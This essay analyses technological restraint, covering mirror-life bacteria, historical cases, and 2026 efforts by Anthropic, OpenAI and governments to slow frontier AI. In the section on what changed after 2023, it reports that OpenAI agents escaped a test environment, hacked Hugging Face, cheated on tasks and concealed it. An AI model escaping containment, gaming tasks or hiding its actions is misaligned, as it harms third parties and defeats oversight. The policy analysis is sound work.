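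Kate Adamala had been trying to build a mirror cell but changed direction in 2023, according to Common Dreams. George Church, another of the 38, had earlier promoted the idea in a book with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes enthusiasts' hopes for an industrial biology that viruses couldn't infect and that wouldn't interact with the rest of life. They had regarded this separation as a form of containment, but the 38 saw that an organism with no natural enemies might be impossible to contain.

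Ireland (2026) notes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that there was a warning as early as 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects afterwards, some as recently as 2019. No group is now known to be working towards a whole mirror organism. This is evidence against the first premise of argument C, that others will build what one group gives up, because some of the people best placed to do the work stopped and nobody has visibly taken their place. But they gave up a distant goal, which is easier than giving up a finished product.

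The group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where James Smith of the fund told Japanese researchers who build artificial cells about the risks. The World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026, and diplomats and scientists debated the subject in Geneva later that year.

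Smith told the Tokyo meeting that mirror life might be possible in ten to 30 years. Kalra, Glickstein and colleagues gave the same range in their RAND guide of November 2026. This agreement carries less weight because one of RAND's five contributors, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the warning in *Science*. Cooper signed it too, and Sweere works for the fund. They are experts, but a small group of people has produced most of the risk assessment.

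Some outsiders are less worried. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one expert who takes the threat "Not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, thinks going from mirror molecules to a living cell would be "an enormous leap" and that much of the discussion is speculative. These are good reasons to doubt that mirror bacteria will exist in ten years, but weaker reasons to put off a ban, since banning something nobody can do yet gives up very little.

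### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants to keep mirror molecules. As drugs, they last longer in the body and tend not to provoke an immune reaction, and researchers also use them to study how cells work. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board considers their risks low but the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to the United Nations University's summary of the board's brief.

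Mirror bacteria might one day produce mirror-image molecules more cheaply, but Adamala and colleagues point out that chemists can make them by other means. The opportunity cost of a ban is therefore only the benefit that mirror bacteria would add over those other means. If a drug cost $300 a dose from a chemical plant and would have cost $100 from mirror bacteria, the ban would cost $200 a dose, not the whole value of the drug. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues more hopefully that the organisms themselves offer opportunities and that the debate has dwelt too much on the dangers. So far those benefits are speculative, and the alternatives are already in use.

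It is hard to decide which steps toward a mirror cell to forbid. Adamala and colleagues would stop work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also lists the genome and the protein set as possible key precursors. Adamala and colleagues would not restrict other research on mirror molecules or most research on ordinary artificial cells.

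The mirror ribosome is a difficult case in between. Ribosomes are the complex molecular machines that cells use to build proteins. A mirror version could produce large mirror proteins for drug research, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to a mirror cell. A laboratory could build one without crossing either of the proposed lines, because it is neither a genome nor a full set of proteins. Banning mirror ribosomes would leave more difficult steps between lawful research and a living organism, but it would also mean giving up some useful drugs or cheaper ways to make them.

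Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). Narrow lines are easier to agree on and enforce. But the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned in late 2025 that research with other aims could accidentally make mirror life possible, and a narrow line drawn late in the process gives less protection against that. Two founding members of the American biosecurity board write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that well-informed people often fail to agree in such disputes because their values lead them to weigh risks and benefits differently.

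Nobody yet checks whether laboratories comply. Funders can refuse grants, as the American government now does, and Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring who buys the building blocks of mirror DNA. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test that could detect mirror organisms, but detecting one outdoors would mean that prevention had already failed.

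### How much the record proves

Lists of cases of restraint suffer from selection bias in both directions. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because hardly anyone remembers the weapons that states didn't build. Few people know, for example, that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But Maas and Grace looked for cases of restraint, and a list of those can't show how often restraint fails. If there were 200 tempting and dangerous technologies in history, 160 cases would mean that people held back 80% of the time, but if there were 10,000, the share would be less than 2%.

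Many cases may also not involve restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but the electric cars also had poor batteries. Valuable inventions can go undeveloped even when nobody opposes them. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould kill bacteria in 1928 and that nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939.

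Maas warns against assuming in hindsight that any abandoned technology must have been useless. Comparing similar countries can help show whether a technology was abandoned because it wasn't useful or because of a political choice. France and Italy could build much the same reactors, but France built dozens and Italy banned nuclear power. Cost alone can't explain that difference, so political choice must have mattered.

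Very few of these restraints are permanent. The Asilomar pause lasted months, and the limits on nuclear weapons and cloning have lasted decades but could still fail. A taboo can also collapse quickly if it depends on a few people. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering for years, until Paul Crutzen, an influential colleague, published an article on it in 2006. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

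Grace complains that people treat any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. Even a temporary limit can slow later progress. Korzekwa writes that nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Then opposition and regulation reduced construction, engineers learned less, and costs rose. But AI may get cheaper even during a halt, because chips keep improving.

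### What made restraint hold

Four features recur in the cases where restraint lasted: few people could build the technology, others could see them building it, demand was weak, and good substitutes existed. No case had all four to a high degree.

| Technology | Who could build it | How visible the work is | Demand | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Industrial states | Fairly visible | Strong | Protection by an ally |
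| Biological weapons | Many states | Easy to hide | Weak | Other weapons |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Visible to colleagues | Strong | A short wait |
| Human cloning | Skilled fertility clinics | Hidden until somebody talks | Weak | Other fertility treatment |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Partly visible through purchases | Weak | Chemically made mirror molecules |
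| Frontier AI | A handful of companies | Data centres are visible, their use is not | Very strong | Existing models, for many tasks |
| Enhanced viruses | Many laboratories | Easy to hide | Weak | Safer experiments |

Frontier AI, like nuclear weapons, has few builders, and they use large facilities. Inspectors who find a reactor know roughly what it is for, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Any treaty on AI would need a way to tell the two apart.

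Demand for AI is the greater obstacle to limiting it. Maas observes that states and companies have found it easiest to abandon projects that needed long and uncertain effort before they earned anything. AI companies can sell almost every model they develop, and each sale helps pay for the next model. An AI company that stopped would lose its business, not just a research goal as the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria did. The past cases therefore suggest that a limit is more likely to succeed if it leaves existing products on the market than if it would end the industry.

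Hardly anybody wants an enhanced virus, but the number of people able to make one is growing, which makes it more likely that someone will. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) puts the cost of synthesising a pathogen at under $100,000, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. The UN advisory board expects the same trend to widen the range of people who might try to create mirror life.

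How strict a limit must be also depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A treaty that keeps most countries from getting nuclear weapons achieves most of its purpose, because nine nuclear states are far better than 20. If one escaped mirror bacterium could spread around the world, stopping most laboratories from making them would not be enough. Korzekwa raises the possibility that even limits as strong as those on nuclear power would be too weak for AI, if a single powerful system could endanger everyone.

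## The attempts of 2026 to slow AI development

In 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies asked for limits on their own work, which made the year a test of argument C, the argument from inevitability. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some training, though no American law required them to.

### What changed after 2023

Dario Amodei of Anthropic started the debate on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he explains why he saw little sense in the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He wondered what developers would do with the extra time, since the models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, which left little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

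He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly confirms this claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

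The other reason is an accident during the summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

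He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from present models. But they will presumably learn even more from the models of 2028, so this reasoning alone could always justify building one more generation before slowing down. The case for slowing down now therefore depends mainly on his forecast of what the next models could do.

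### What Anthropic promised and did

Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. None of these proposals requires halting training. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access, since the other proposals depend on rivals and governments.

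Anthropic began to act on that commitment within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), it and the consultancy Accenture say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access.

METR soon disagreed with its host in public, which is a good sign of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers go faster. Readers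 therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and competition limits how much any evaluator can publish.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, responds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run.

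On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five parts, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the steps that Anthropic has taken by itself:

| Proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | It publishes risk reports, some of which METR reviews |
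| Government or licensed testers can block training and release | It has paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | METR and Accenture have started |
| A new model can't help to improve the next one for 60–90 days | It will wait 14 days |
| Companies can't train or release models whose safety lags behind their abilities | It has put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest |

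Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so the company could drop them.

### How much 14 days would slow things down

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but after the sequel he revised his estimate to 85 km/h. Häggström himself wants the car to stop. Even if AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

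The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If each new model makes research 50% faster than the last, a 14-day wait would delay progress by less than five days, and six such waits would delay it by four weeks. A 90-day wait would delay progress by 30 days, and six would delay it by about six months.

With a 14-day wait, a company could build at most 26 generations a year in which each model helped to build the next, and with a 90-day wait, at most four. Anthropic's rule would therefore barely affect development at its present speed, but it would prevent AI from redesigning itself repeatedly within a week. Amodei makes a similar point in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), and says the company may lengthen the wait.

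Anthropic gives up more by delaying pretraining. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused the delay.

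Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to mind. But AI shares fell in September after the first calls for a slowdown. Six weeks was also a small sacrifice for a company that had just raised $81 billion on the stock market.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei asked. Heath reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). When Amodei's essay came out, Altman backed it and said slowing down would be worth the drawbacks (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices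 Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). The heads of Google's and Elon Musk's AI companies agreed within a day, but Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of the industry, did not.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others will too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps to slow down without that assurance, which counts against the strongest form of his view. But OpenAI had just lost control of a model, and Anthropic's delay is short.

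In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and also called continuing to build smarter AI "imperative".

Any agreement between the companies to slow down could be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).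 A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on a limit among themselves.

### What governments offered

In early December, Congress was considering several bills that could slow AI development but had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would be too late if Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months is right.

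Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they follow it. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

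The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

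Trump's tone softened in November. According to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His statements are compatible with promises like those in the accord, but hardly with the law that Amodei wants.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures would not themselves slow AI development, but any later limit on it would need the independent checks.

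### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The main objection in Washington is that China would not slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead.

Chinese commentators saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua as saying that American firms want others to slow down "while they keep running". Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but Anthropic has since done so by at least six weeks. The suspicion about containment has some basis, since Amodei wants to tighten controls on chip exports to China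 while the industry slows down. A Chinese official could reasonably read the offer as a request to stay behind. Still, the American and Chinese governments took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The objection also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed without new American models to learn from. They learn partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese development call it one factor among several.

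To see why this matters, suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries normally make 12 months of progress a year. The table shows the position after an American slowdown of one year:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | United States halves its speed | United States stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| One third | 4 months ahead | Level |
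| Two thirds | 6 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| All | 8 months ahead | 8 months ahead |

In this example, the United States keeps some lead at half speed even if China needs no help. A complete stop is much riskier. The table also makes the slowdown look somewhat better than it is, because Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on the market. A country that only copied could catch up this way but not overtake the leader.

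The starting gap is also uncertain. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, but that figure can't be converted directly into months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If a small advantage wouldn't lead to dominance, losing a few months of the lead would do little harm.

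American companies could also keep training but withhold their newest models from the public, as Anthropic is now doing until it can detect misuse better. Competitors can't distil a model they can't query. This would protect the lead better than a halt to training, but it would do nothing about accidents inside the companies.

### Chips and inspections

The few frontier developers rely on even fewer suppliers. NVIDIA designs most of their chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Governments that controlled these suppliers could restrict new chips without inspecting laboratories. Amodei supports three American bills on export controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to check where exported chips are.

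Chips that companies already own are harder to control, because inspectors can't tell from outside what a data centre is doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and that developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record.

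The sample can be small. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips (1 − 0.99^300). But inspectors have to know about all the chips, because the sample would miss any in a hidden data centre. They would therefore also need sales records and ways of spotting unusual demand for electricity.

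Limits on the computing used to train AI models weaken as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that takes 27 times as much computing to train today. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered machines in ordinary universities. They could restrict research on algorithms instead, but that would be harder to enforce because new ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

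Financial commitments also make a slowdown harder. Suppose a company has promised to pay $40 billion a year for computing, earns $30 billion a year from its present models, and expects a stronger model to bring in another $20 billion. A year's delay would turn a $10 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. The company could offset part of that loss by using some of the spare computing to serve more customers. OpenAI had so little spare computing in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. But a company that bought computing in the expectation of rapid progress still has a strong reason to oppose a limit, and that reason grows as it signs more contracts.

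### A treaty to stop

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took more than ten times as many. Inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify, but it would let people keep using existing AI.

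The institute thinks this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but concedes that they lack the political will. The United States and China would have to let inspectors into facilities that matter to their economies and armed forces. Each would also have to believe that the danger outweighed the advantage of winning.

Amodei rejects such a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", and would start with democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this is too narrow for a danger as large as he describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. But the United Nations couldn't force its most powerful members to accept inspections either.

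### The case against slowing down

People who think a slowdown is unnecessary can point to METR's own conclusion that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI paused its training without a law requiring it to. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid accidents, which drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Stronger AI can also improve safety. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems, and its own models did much of the searching. A slowdown would delay such defences and new medicines.

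Opponents of a slowdown can also argue that it wouldn't work. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. Even without that belief, a limit restrains only those who obey it, and careful companies are the most likely to obey. A slowdown could also entrench today's leaders. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Trent says the call to slow the frontier "functions like a moat", and Huang is among those who oppose that call. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei made his proposal while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

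### The case for slowing down

Advocates of a slowdown can answer that METR's reassurance applies only to the models of July, and that METR also found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI paused only after a model had escaped. The first escape of a more capable model might do irreparable damage, so reacting to accidents becomes more dangerous as AI improves. Commercial incentives to avoid harm are also weaker than they look, because companies would bear only part of it.

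A partial or temporary slowdown could also be worthwhile. Slowing the leading American developers for a few months would require only a handful of companies to cooperate, and researchers could use the time to study models that already misbehave in instructive ways. Rivalry with China is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a weak one against a delay much shorter than the American lead. Secret data centres and better algorithms would also undermine a six-month slowdown less than a ten-year one.

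The charge that big companies would benefit is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare a start-up with a weaker model unless it was about to catch up. Lawmakers who worry about his motives can give a public regulator the power to set limits, as Karpf's comparison with banks suggests.

Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. Extending it while OpenAI pulled ahead would be much better evidence than a six-week delay that Anthropic is willing to slow down.
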